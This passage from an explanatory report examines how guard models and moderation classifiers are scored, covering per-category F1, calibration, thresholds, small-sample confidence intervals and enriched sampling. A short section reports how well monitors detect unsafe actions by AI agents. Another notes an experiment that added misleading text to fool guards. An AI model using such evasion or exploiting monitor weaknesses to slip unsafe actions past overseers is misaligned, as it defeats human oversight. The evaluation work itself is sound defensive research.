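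The best-known moderation contest, the 2018 Jigsaw toxic-comment challenge, used this measure. Entrants labelled Wikipedia comments for six kinds of toxicity, including threats. According to a copy of the rules in the repository *toxic comments classification*, the organizers ranked entries by the mean of the six labels' areas under the ROC curve. The winning entry scored about 0.9885. A total failure on threats would have been visible in this mean, since random scores for that label would have lowered it by about 0.08. The mean was a much weaker guide to how many threats an entry would find at a usable threshold.

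Threats made up 478 of the 159,571 training comments and 211 of the roughly 64,000 test comments. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) reports the area under the ROC curve on each label for a later classifier built on Meta's Llama 2. The area was 0.9931 for threats and at least 0.9999 for the other five labels, which gives a mean of 0.9988. An area of 0.9931 is compatible with finding 90% of the threats while wrongly flagging 1% of the other comments. On this test set, that would mean 190 hits and 638 false alarms, or a precision of 0.23. The same area is also compatible with much better results, so it doesn't determine the precision.

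Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020), in *A little goes a long way*, measured precision and recall for threats directly. A BERT model trained on all the comments scored 0.54 on both, so it missed almost half of the threats. An older type of neural network found only a third. Neither model was a contest entry. Both flagged a comment only if "threat" was more probable than "not a threat", so a lower threshold might have found more threats.

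Juuti and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.77 for BERT, which is the average of its F1 for threats and its F1 for non-threats. The F1 for non-threats was always about 1.00, so a classifier that flags nothing scores 0.50 on that average. In all 30 runs with only 25 threats in the training data, BERT flagged nothing.

### Are guard models calibrated?

The rule of half the best F1, and any threshold based on how serious a miss is, can be applied directly only if the probabilities are calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The best model for user prompts had an average error of 14.4%, and the best for AI responses had 11.4%. Several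 models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Simple corrections helped in some cases, but none worked for every model and dataset.

Liu and colleagues tested calibration only for the decision between safe and unsafe, because the models' taxonomies differ. Calibration by category could be better or worse. The usual measure of calibration error would be a poor test for a rare category, because negatives dominate it. In the running example, a classifier that gave every message a probability of zero for sexual content involving minors would have a calibration error of only 0.2% and a recall of zero.

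More recent tests suggest that the common threshold of 0.5 is often wrong. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that F1 peaked at thresholds of around 0.1 for Llama Guard 3 and for ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model from Google. If these models were calibrated, a best threshold of 0.1 would imply a best F1 of only 0.2. But at a threshold of 0.5, their average F1 scores were 0.78 and 0.75 on six other datasets used in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026). Many messages with a score of 0.1 are probably much more than 10% likely to be harmful.

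Lek and colleagues also show that a model can rank responses well but classify them poorly at a given threshold. On one set of AI responses, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an AUPRC of 0.91 but an F1 of only 0.26 at a threshold of 0.5. Qwen3Guard had the highest average AUPRC of the models tested, but their own LLaDA-Guard had a higher average F1 (0.849 against 0.828) and a lower calibration error (0.088 against 0.138). These results also cover only the overall split between safe and unsafe.

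Recalibration or a different threshold can't always make up for poor scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons in text before it answers. The model gives 99.8% of messages a score of almost exactly zero or one, which leaves almost no range in which to set a threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. By contrast, a version that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which a single correction reduced to 1.5%.

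Thresholds may also fail to carry over to new data. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence cutoff so that a model would decide at least 80% of development cases itself and pass the rest to a reviewer. Without calibration training, the model decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three new benchmarks.

### Separate thresholds in current guard models

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing system, argues that models such as Qwen3Guard can't have adjustable thresholds because they write their verdicts as text. This seems too strong for the overall verdict, since Lek and colleagues obtained graded scores from Qwen3Guard. Setting thresholds for individual categories is harder, because the model writes the category only after the verdict.

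The most detailed example of separate thresholds is Alibaba's *PGuard* (Junyu Lin, Mengjie Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gives each of 29 harm categories its own threshold, with different values for user messages and AI responses and for text and images. In one version, thresholds for text messages from users range from 12% for legal advice to 86% for pornographic content, so a single threshold would suit this model badly. The threshold for "Minor Abuse & Exploitation" is 48% for text and 10% when the message includes an image.

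But separate thresholds aren't necessarily cautious for the severe categories. Many of the values for images are exactly 10%, and none is lower, so 10% was probably the lowest value the developers allowed. A platform that wanted to catch more child abuse might need a lower threshold.

Another version has thresholds of 71% for pornographic content and 76% for child abuse in text messages from users. As in *Koa-decision*, the probabilities within a task group add up to 1. If these two categories are in the same group, as seems likely, a sexual message about a child could get 50% for each and trigger neither flag.

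## How far apart are overall and category scores in tests of guard models?

Guard models do much worse at naming the right harm category than at deciding whether a message is unsafe. In one large test, the difference in F1 was as much as 0.66. Much of that difference came from mismatches between the models' taxonomies and the test's, but about 0.2 remained after the researchers trained the models on the test's own categories. In other tests, models with nearly the same average had different weak categories.

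A macro-average in a results table isn't always an average over harm categories. The macro-F1 of 0.909 for the smaller model in *HaloGuard 1.0* is an average over seven benchmarks, whose scores range from 0.835 to 1.00. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a model that predicts harm categories as a step towards its verdict, but the paper's macro-averaged F1 scores cover only the verdict of safe or unsafe.

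### Before and after training on the test's categories

Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, the 15-category test, from nine datasets with different taxonomies. Three language models from different companies relabelled all 32,460 conversations. Mo and colleagues accepted the labels for the 20,133 conversations on which the models agreed completely, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. This puts the human effort where it is most useful, but any mistake that all three models shared is still in the test.

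The researchers set aside two of the nine datasets and split the rest, using 80% for training and 20% (about 5,160 conversations) for testing. They scored guard models before and after fine-tuning them on the training portion. The table also includes their own system, RouteGuard, in which a first model identifies the kinds of harm a conversation may involve and passes the conversation to one or more of five specialist models. Unsafe F1 measures the overall decision, so it is an any-category score.

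| Model | Unsafe F1 | Micro-F1 over categories | Macro-F1 over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.699 | 0.138 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, as released | 0.802 | 0.375 | 0.266 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, as released | 0.756 | 0.484 | 0.408 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.905 | 0.704 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 0.913 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, fine-tuned | 0.909 | 0.711 | 0.697 |
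| RouteGuard-8B | 0.915 | 0.722 | 0.710 |

The category scores of the released models are a poor measure of what they can recognize. Llama Guard 3 8B has a macro-F1 of 0.039 here, but Cruz Filho and colleagues measured 0.556 for the same model on seven categories that they matched to its hazard codes. Qwen3Guard has nine categories, one of which, jailbreak, has no counterpart in GuardZoo. If each of the other eight matches one of GuardZoo's 15 categories, the model scores zero on the remaining seven, and its macro-F1 can't exceed 8/15, or 0.53. Mo and colleagues don't explain how they matched the categories.

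Fine-tuning removes most of the taxonomy mismatch because the models learn GuardZoo's categories. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the difference between unsafe F1 and macro-F1 shrinks from 0.54 to 0.21, so mismatched taxonomies may account for around 60% of it. This estimate is rough because fine-tuning also teaches a model the habits of GuardZoo's labellers. Part of the remaining 0.21 arises because choosing among 15 categories is harder than judging whether a conversation is unsafe, so failing categories don't explain all of it. The 0.21 may also be too small, because the category scores cover only unsafe conversations and false alarms on safe ones don't lower them.

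Mo and colleagues don't print the 15 category scores, so any of these averages could hide a failing category.

RouteGuard's overall score may hide a category that the system never detects. The paper lists the categories that each of the five specialist models handles, and none of the lists includes terrorism and organized crime. The omission may be an error in the paper. If it isn't, RouteGuard can never flag that category, and its macro-F1 of 0.710, the best in the table, is the average of a zero and 14 other category scores with a mean of 0.761.

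Mo and colleagues do give macro-F1 for the five groups of categories. For what appears to be the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B, it ranges from 0.74 for social risks, such as hate and misinformation, to 0.83 for the safety of AI agents. These scores are too high to be components of the overall 0.705, because the 15 categories would average 0.73 even if terrorism scored zero. The researchers probably calculated the group scores on a narrower set of conversations, perhaps only those in each group, which would leave out many false alarms.

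After fine-tuning, two smaller models, Qwen3Guard-0.6B and Llama Guard 3 1B, have almost the same unsafe F1 (0.898 and 0.899) and micro-F1 (0.698 and 0.700), but their macro-F1 scores are 0.627 and 0.676. A drop in F1 from 0.75 to zero in a single category would be enough to cause that difference.

### Results on unfamiliar data

All the models did worse on the two datasets that Mo and colleagues set aside, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation test set, which together contain 6,663 conversations. The fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B and a mid-sized version of RouteGuard both had an unsafe F1 of about 0.66, but RouteGuard was better at naming categories, with a micro-F1 of 0.531 against 0.464 and a macro-F1 of 0.310 against 0.289. A developer who compared only the unsafe F1 scores would see no reason to prefer either system.

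Some of the drop in macro-F1 may be artificial. Neither dataset was designed to test AI agents, so GuardZoo's agent safety category probably has few or no positives in either. A category without positives can lower the average, depending on how its F1 is defined.

The drop in Qwen3Guard-8B's unsafe F1, from 0.913 to 0.369, is harder to dismiss. The model still classified 81% of the conversations correctly, presumably because most of them were harmless. Even performance on the overall decision can therefore depend heavily on whether the test data resembles the training data.

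Retraining a model on new categories can also weaken its performance on old ones. When Mo and colleagues introduced the five groups of harms one after another and fine-tuned single models on each new group, the models got worse at earlier categories. A developer who adds a category should therefore retest the existing ones.

### Similar averages with different weak categories

Cruz Filho and colleagues report every category score. Their main test has 1,176 harmful prompts from the public part of AILuminate, each with one label. They converted the benchmark's hazard codes to their own seven merged categories and didn't check the result against human judgment. The table shows F1 for two sizes of Llama Guard 3.

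| Category | Prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 | +0.165 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.634 | −0.121 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 | −0.028 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 | +0.068 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.417 | −0.028 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.407 | +0.009 |
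| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.366 | +0.018 |
| Macro-F1 | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.545 | +0.011 |

The 95% confidence intervals of the two macro-averages overlap almost completely, so this test can't establish which model is better overall. But a platform most concerned about instructions for weapons would probably prefer the larger model, and one most concerned about hate speech might prefer the smaller.

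The smaller model may lead on hate partly because it is more likely to flag any prompt. It wrongly flagged 11.5% of a separate set of 600 harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the larger model. The 1,176 prompts include no harmless ones, so macro-F1 doesn't reflect this difference.

Cruz Filho and colleagues also scored block-or-pass decisions on their full benchmark of 6,361 prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B blocked 73.6% of the harmful prompts, and 99.3% of what it blocked was harmful, which gives an F1 of 0.85. The high precision is partly due to the benchmark's makeup, since nine out of ten prompts are harmful. On the same benchmark, F1 for harmful advice was about 0.20 and recall was about 0.14.

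The researchers blame the category's definition, mainly because the model with 8 billion parameters did about as badly on harmful advice as a network with about 4 million. They propose limiting the category to specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice, and classifying advice on committing an act under the category for that act. They also want clearer guidance on the boundary between violent and nonviolent crime, where models made mistakes in both directions.

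The small networks learned from labels that Llama Guard 3 8B had produced, so they would inherit its blind spots whatever the cause, which weakens the argument from size. Llama Guard 3 1B wasn't trained this way in the study, but it comes from the same family. Finding the same weakness in another developer's guard model would be better evidence. Cruz Filho and colleagues didn't compare other developers' guards because those guards' taxonomies don't fit the study's seven categories.

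Self-harm had the fewest training examples of the seven categories in the study, yet all the stronger models did better on it than on sensitive information, harmful advice or illicit acts. One reason is that the researchers gave rare categories more weight in training. When they removed this weighting from one small network, its F1 for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.422 to 0.251. The network also flagged less of everything, so its false alarms on harmless prompts fell from 16.7% to 9.0%, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who checked only false alarms.

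### A test with hundreds of narrow categories

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 items. Its more than 400 risk categories come from the published policies of social networks, employers, regulators and other organizations. For each rule in a policy, a language model with few safety restrictions wrote examples meant to break it, and a second prompt was used to generate a harmless version of each with as few changes as possible. Each item is labeled according to the instruction used to generate it, so an example meant to break a rule counts as unsafe even if it doesn't break it.

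The F1 scores for each category in this test, also known as GuardSet-X, measure only how well a guard model tells safe items from unsafe ones, regardless of the label it gives them. The weak scores therefore mean that the model failed to flag unsafe items at all, which is more worrying than flagging them under the wrong label.

The Instagram part of the test has 17,064 items in 23 categories. These are some of the results for Llama Guard 3 8B:

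| Instagram category | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and malicious code | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| Protected-class harassment | 0.777 | 0.668 |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 0.744 | 0.723 |
| Mean of all 23 categories | 0.575 | 0.453 |
| Dangerous organizations and extremism | 0.516 | 0.355 |
| Graphic violence and gore | 0.311 | 0.187 |
| Platform abuse and enforcement evasion | 0.217 | 0.123 |

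The mean doesn't describe any of these categories well. The model detects almost three quarters of the child sexual exploitation but less than a fifth of the graphic violence. The failure on platform abuse is less surprising, because ban evasion is mainly a problem for the platform's operator and a general guard model may have no category for it.

The main results table in *POLY-GUARD* has even less detail. It gives Llama Guard 3 8B an F1 of 0.612 for messaging platforms, which is the mean of its averages for Instagram (0.575) and X (0.649). The low score for graphic violence is therefore averaged twice, first with other categories and then across the two platforms.

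Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail shows a similar spread on YouTube's rules. Its mean F1 is 0.467, but it scores 0.812 on hate speech, 0.275 on violent extremism and terrorism, and 0.063 on impersonation.

A model's average score can also rise while its scores in some categories fall. The average on the Instagram items rose from 0.294 for Meta's first Llama Guard to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. Over the same four generations, F1 for sexual solicitation and prostitution fell with each new version, from 0.774 to 0.691, 0.673 and then 0.605. Kang and colleagues recommend that testers report common and emerging risks separately so that such losses are visible.

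A model can also have similar scores across categories and still perform poorly. On the Instagram items, Llama Guard 3 1B has an F1 between 0.42 and 0.53 in every category. Its average F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.50, and half the items are unsafe, so its flags were no better than chance. Cruz Filho and colleagues got much better results from the same model, which suggests that it was set up incorrectly in the Instagram test.

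Kang and colleagues cite the model as evidence that smaller guards can match larger ones. Its F1 averaged over all the domains is 0.485, against 0.423 for Llama Guard 3 8B. But in a balanced test, flagging items by coin toss has an expected F1 of about 0.50, and flagging everything scores 0.667. The model ranked higher on average F1 even though it flagged items more or less at random and Llama Guard 3 8B found most of the child sexual exploitation.

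Kang and colleagues also found that guards resisted attacks better in severe categories. They added text designed to mislead the guards to items based on the European Union's AI Act, and the attacks succeeded less often for practices the law prohibits than for less strictly regulated ones. However, this experiment used only items that all five guards had flagged before the attack, so it can't show how many severe items the guards miss without an attack.

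### How the choice of messages changes a category's score

A score also depends on how the test's messages present the harm. Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, generated queries about two topics, medical advice and self-harm, from detailed lists of subtopics, user groups and countries. They ran three unnamed guard models on these queries, on queries written by people, and on queries that a language model produced from a simple prompt. The table shows the share of queries that each guard classified as safe.

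| Topic and guard | Human-written | Simple prompt | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, guard A | 67.1% | 1.7% | 78.8% |
| Medical advice, guard B | 60.3% | 68.4% | 81.4% |
| Medical advice, guard C | 32.2% | 29.2% | 50.2% |
| Self-harm, guard A | 29.6% | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| Self-harm, guard B | 13.7% | 11.3% | 56.4% |
| Self-harm, guard C | 40.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% |

Each guard let through more of NodeSyn's queries on medical advice than on self-harm. Rashid and colleagues note that these guards have no category for medical advice, so the difference is largely due to another mismatch between taxonomies.

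The differences within a topic are harder to explain that way. Guard B would have a recall of 0.86 for self-harm on the human-written queries and 0.44 on the NodeSyn queries. Rashid and colleagues suspect that the guards detect explicit content but miss indirect queries. Guard A's 1.7% may have a simpler explanation. The prompt for those medical queries specified that each one include an attempt to get around safety rules, and the guard may have reacted to those attempts instead of the medical content.

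These recall figures are valid only if a guard should flag every query, which is doubtful. Rashid and colleagues had people check that the queries were relevant to the topic, but a relevant query can be harmless. For example, a nurse can ask how to judge the severity of a self-inflicted injury without breaking any rule.

The same problem affects their test of chatbots' answers. On answers to NodeSyn's self-harm queries, the three guards flagged between 0.56% and 4.21%, while a language model judge rated 10% to 25% as harmful or risky, depending on the chatbot. The judge's instructions counted some answers as risky if they discussed self-harm without offering sources of help, and a guard that checks only for prohibited content would not be expected to flag those.

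### Monitors for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks through a series of actions, such as opening files or sending messages. A guard model for agents checks single actions or the whole record of a task, called a trajectory. This raises questions that don't come up in ordinary moderation, such as whether the danger came from the user or from a web page the agent read.

*AgentDoG* (2026) presents a guard model that answers three questions about an unsafe trajectory. It correctly identified the source of the risk in 82.0% of cases, the resulting harm in 58.4%, and how the agent failed in 32.4%. The best results from five general-purpose language models were 41.6%, 38.0% and 22.4%. The same paper introduced the test, ATBench, so its guard probably had the advantage of learning the test's definitions in training. Each figure is an accuracy over all the possible answers to a question, so it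 could hide a type of harm that the guard never identifies.

Other guard models don't appear in that comparison. *ATBench* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, explains that researchers tried to get detailed answers from them but left out the results because the models didn't follow the required format. That is fair for a table of accuracies, but it means readers can compare these guards only on the overall decision. *AgentDoG* reports that several had high precision but low recall on that decision because they overlooked unsafe intermediate steps.

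*OSGuard* (2026) has a clearer example of two similar overall scores. It tests whether a monitor can classify a computer-operating agent's actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. DeAction, a monitoring method, had an overall accuracy of 58%, and a simpler monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt, had 60.2%. On the part of the test with explicitly unsafe proposed actions, DeAction's accuracy was 35.2% and the simpler monitor's was 57.1%. DeAction offset most of that gap with higher accuracy on other parts of the test, including ordinary computer tasks.

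Both monitors used the same underlying model, so the 22-point gap comes from the monitoring method. Even the monitor with the most balanced results in this test did worst on unsafe actions, with an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for unrelated actions and 0.85 for allowed ones.

### Which categories are weak, and why?

*SafeAtlas-VL* adds results for 15 categories of text and images. Its guard model chose the correct category for 2,990 of 3,900 harmful items, or 76.7%. The table compares the model's strongest and weakest categories with those from the other tests. For the Instagram items, the table uses the mean F1 of all 19 guards, calculated from the scores in the paper.

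| Test and measure | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz Filho and colleagues, F1 of Llama Guard 3 8B | Physical harm 0.78, sexual content 0.73 | Illicit acts 0.38, sensitive information 0.39, harmful advice 0.42 |
| Kang and colleagues, mean F1 on Instagram items | Protected-class harassment 0.64, sexual solicitation 0.58, child sexual exploitation 0.57 | Identity misrepresentation 0.24, platform abuse 0.33, brand and copyright violations 0.33 |
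| *SafeAtlas-VL*, share of items named correctly | Risky financial practices 0.88, defamation 0.85, toxic content 0.84 | False beliefs 0.53, trade and compliance 0.62, influence operations 0.65 |

The taxonomies differ too much for an exact comparison, but two kinds of weak category recur. One is deception about identity or facts. Impersonation had the lowest mean F1 on Instagram, YouTube (0.28) and Spotify (0.27), and false beliefs and influence operations were among the weakest categories in *SafeAtlas-VL*. The other is advice, which scored poorly in the study by Cruz Filho and colleagues and in *NodeSyn*.

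The text in these categories often looks ordinary. A message from someone pretending to be a bank employee can read exactly like one from a real bank employee, and whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it. Hate speech and toxic content more often contain words that mark them as harmful. But defamation was one of the strongest categories in *SafeAtlas-VL*, even though it also depends on facts outside the text. And Llama Guard 3 8B missed most graphic violence, despite the distinctive vocabulary of that category.

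The number of test items in each category doesn't explain the pattern. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, the model correctly named 85% of the 103 defamation items but 53% of the 114 false-belief items. Having few training examples can weaken a model's performance on a category, as the self-harm experiment showed, but most of these papers don't report how many each category had.

The most severe categories didn't consistently have the lowest scores. On the Instagram items, the guards' mean F1 was 0.57 for child sexual exploitation and 0.46 for all categories. On YouTube, child safety was close to the average, at 0.50 against 0.49. Individual guards differed widely. On YouTube's child safety rules, F1 was 0.23 for the first Llama Guard and 0.80 for a guard built on GPT-4o.

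These results also don't show whether a guard recognizes child sexual abuse as such, the decision that matters most for reporting to the authorities. Kang and colleagues measured only whether the guards flagged the messages. Cruz Filho and colleagues merged child sexual abuse with other sexual content, and Mo and colleagues had a separate category for child abuse but didn't print its score.

It is also unclear how many of the weak categories are missing from the guards' taxonomies. For example, OpenAI's moderation model has no category for impersonation, and its F1 for identity misrepresentation was 0.007. Testers could find out by adding a definition of the category to a guard's instructions and rerunning the test, as Inan and colleagues did with the original Llama Guard. GuardZoo's results before and after fine-tuning come closest to such a test, and Mo and colleagues could extend them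 by publishing all 15 category scores for both versions of each model.

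## How many examples does a category need before its score means anything?

Publishing a score for every category would expose many weak ones, but a score from a handful of positives is very uncertain. The classifier in the running example finds 4 of the 20 messages about minors. Its measured recall is 0.20, but its recall on other such messages could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.42. Even a classifier that found all 20 might miss one such message in seven. Good evidence of a recall above 0.99 takes about 300 positives, and finding that many in ordinary traffic can require labelling more than a million messages.

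### What 20 positives can show

The range from 0.08 to 0.42 is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion. For a recall of p measured on n positives, the formula is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.20 and n = 20, it gives 0.248 ± 0.168. The size of the whole test set doesn't appear in the formula, so the other 9,980 messages do nothing to make this recall more certain.

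Many testers use a simpler interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes, giving 1.00 ± 0, or no uncertainty, for 20 hits out of 20.

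Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, calculated separately for each part of a test. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo warns against reporting any statistics on fewer than 15 items, and against bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by resampling the test items) on fewer than 100.

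F1 isn't a simple average, so it needs a different method. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian method, which gives an interval from 0.14 to 0.56 for the running example's F1 of 0.32.

When a classifier misses nothing, a one-sided bound is more useful. If its true recall is R, it finds all n positives with probability Rⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of R at which this probability falls to 5%:

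lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 positives that is 0.86. Turning the formula around gives the number of positives, all of them found, that would support a recall above R:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R

For R = 0.99, n is 299. A single miss raises it to 473.

| Positives | 95% interval if the classifier finds 90% | Lower bound if it finds all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.970 |
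| 300 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.997 |

Published tests can be at the small end of this table. The Llama Guard test had only about 25 self-harm prompts, so the recall of 0.80 for OpenAI's service has an interval from 0.61 to 0.91.

Comparing two classifiers on so few positives is harder still. The second classifier in the section on averages finds 7 of the 20 messages about minors. Suppose those are the four that the first classifier finds plus three more. If the two were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same classifier a quarter of the time. To meet the usual 5% standard, the classifiers would have to disagree on at least six messages, all in the same direction, so 20 positives can't reliably reveal a difference in recall smaller than 0.30. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations in which testers justify their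 sample size and report the smallest effect they could detect.

All of these intervals concern messages outside the test. On the 20 test messages themselves, the classifier's recall is exactly 0.20. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of items from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The second matters to a platform because its users will write new messages.

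### How OpenAI looked for rare messages

Markov and colleagues faced this shortage when they built an early version of OpenAI's moderation model in 2022. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled included self-harm, and 0.017% included hateful threats. At those rates, a tester would need about 750,000 random prompts to collect 299 positives for self-harm, and about 1.76 million to collect the same number for hateful threats.

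Even the rates are uncertain. Another random sample in the same paper gives 0.09% and 0.03%. That sample seems to have had about 6,000 messages, so 0.03% would be two hateful threats. The 95% interval for two in 6,000 is 0.01% to 0.12%, which includes both figures.

To find more examples, the researchers used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the messages that people label next. In each of three rounds, the model scored 500,000 production messages, and the researchers selected about 2,000 for labelling. They took some at random, some with high scores for a category, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. They then retrained the model before the next round.

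This raised the share of every category 10- to 22-fold. Sexual content involving minors rose from 0.24% of the selected messages to 2.42%, and hateful threats from 0.03% to 0.67%. At 0.67%, about 45,000 labelled messages would contain 299 hateful threats. But the 22-fold increase for threats is rough, because it depends on those two messages in the random sample.

Markov and colleagues also tested how much different kinds of training data helped. They started with about 90,000 public examples, added 69,000 synthetic ones, and then added 60,000 labelled production messages. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on production traffic, averaged over three training runs.

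| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With production data too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
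| Mean of the eight | 0.385 | 0.458 | 0.713 |

Production data made the largest difference, especially for self-harm. The synthetic data raised the mean but nearly halved the score for extremely graphic violence. A developer who looked only at the mean would have missed that drop.

Unlabelled production messages also helped. The researchers used them in a training method that pushes the model towards features common to public and production text. When all the labelled data was public, this method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. When the training data also included labelled production messages, it raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

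These scores probably have wide margins of error. The validation set had about 5,500 production messages, and the paper doesn't give the number of positives in each category. If hateful threats made up 0.017% of the set, it would contain about one. If the researchers had enriched the set as strongly as their training data, it would contain about 37. Either number is too small to show that the model detects hateful threats (0.851) as well as hate in general (0.843).

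The label audits described in the first section used even smaller samples of ten messages with each label. Even if all ten labels were correct, about a quarter of all such labels could still be wrong. Ten messages are enough to spot a category that the labellers have misunderstood, which was the purpose of the audits, but too few for a published score.

### What an enriched sample can measure

A test can include far more of a rare category than real traffic does. Recall survives this as long as the positives in the test resemble those in traffic. Precision doesn't, because it changes with prevalence:

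precision = (recall × prevalence) / [recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly flags. In the running example it is 1 in 9,980, and precision is 0.80. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 0.98 on a test where 299 of 10,000 messages were about minors, and 0.25 on traffic where 0.017% were.

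Reweighting a test score to real prevalence can't make up for scarce data. The running example has only one false alarm, so its false-alarm rate is very uncertain. Even if recall were exactly 0.20, precision at a prevalence of 0.017% would range from 0.06 to 0.66 across the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate.

On a live platform, precision is easier to measure than recall. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that measuring precision only requires labeling a random sample of flagged messages. Measuring recall requires looking for violations among the messages the classifier didn't flag. If 0.1% of those messages are violations, estimating that share to within 20% of its value takes about 96,000 randomly sampled and labeled messages.

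A European Union law requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation without defining the term. For a paper on this law, researchers built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments that had an accuracy of nearly 95% but a recall of 33%. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead.

To reduce the cost, Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling. A separate classifier sorts the unflagged messages into bins by how likely they are to be violations, and people label a random sample from each bin. The tester then weights each bin by its size:

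estimated share of misses = Σ (messages in bin / all unflagged messages) × (share of violations in the bin's sample)

A poor sorting classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people make the final decisions. The method reduced the number of labels needed by up to half in simulations and by 15% to 42% in a study of six Reddit communities. In a similar simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), stratification reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 around a true value of 0.95. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses a related method, importance sampling, for rare categories when testers can label very few examples.

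Enrichment can go too far. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. Pinterest is more likely to sample items with more views and higher risk scores, and gives them correspondingly less weight in the estimate. This produced 6 to 11 times as many positives as sampling by views alone.

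When the researchers greatly exaggerated the risk scores in a simulation, the share of positives in the sample rose from 1.9% to 20%, but the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide. A few items that had been very unlikely to enter the sample had enormous weights and dominated the estimate. The number of positives alone therefore doesn't show how precise a reweighted score is.

### When the classifier chooses its own test

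Testers often look for rare positives among the messages that a classifier flags. If they use the same classifier they are testing, its recall will look too high. In the running example, suppose testers label all 5 messages flagged for sexual content involving minors, plus a random 1,000 of the other 9,995. They find all 4 hits but, on average, only 1.6 of the 16 misses. Recall in this sample is about 4 / 5.6 = 0.71, although the classifier's recall on the full test set is 0.20.

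Counting each unflagged message in the sample ten times corrects for this on average, but the result is very noisy. Recall is estimated as 0.29 if the sample contains one miss and 0.17 if it contains two. Nearly one sample in five contains no misses, and testers would then report a recall of 1.00. A second, independent classifier can help find more of the misses, but testers still need a random sample of the messages that neither classifier flagged, since both may miss the same ones.

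People who see the classifier's answer may also tend to agree with it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which sorts security incidents into categories, used blind labelling so that the reference labels wouldn't repeat the classifier's mistakes. Precision ranged from 93% in the best category to 13% in the worst.

Collecting only the items that a classifier gets wrong distorts the score in the opposite direction, making recall look too low. Some of the apparent failures are also labeling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines this problem in image tests, where selecting items that models get wrong increases the share of label errors.

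### A few wrong labels can swamp a rare category

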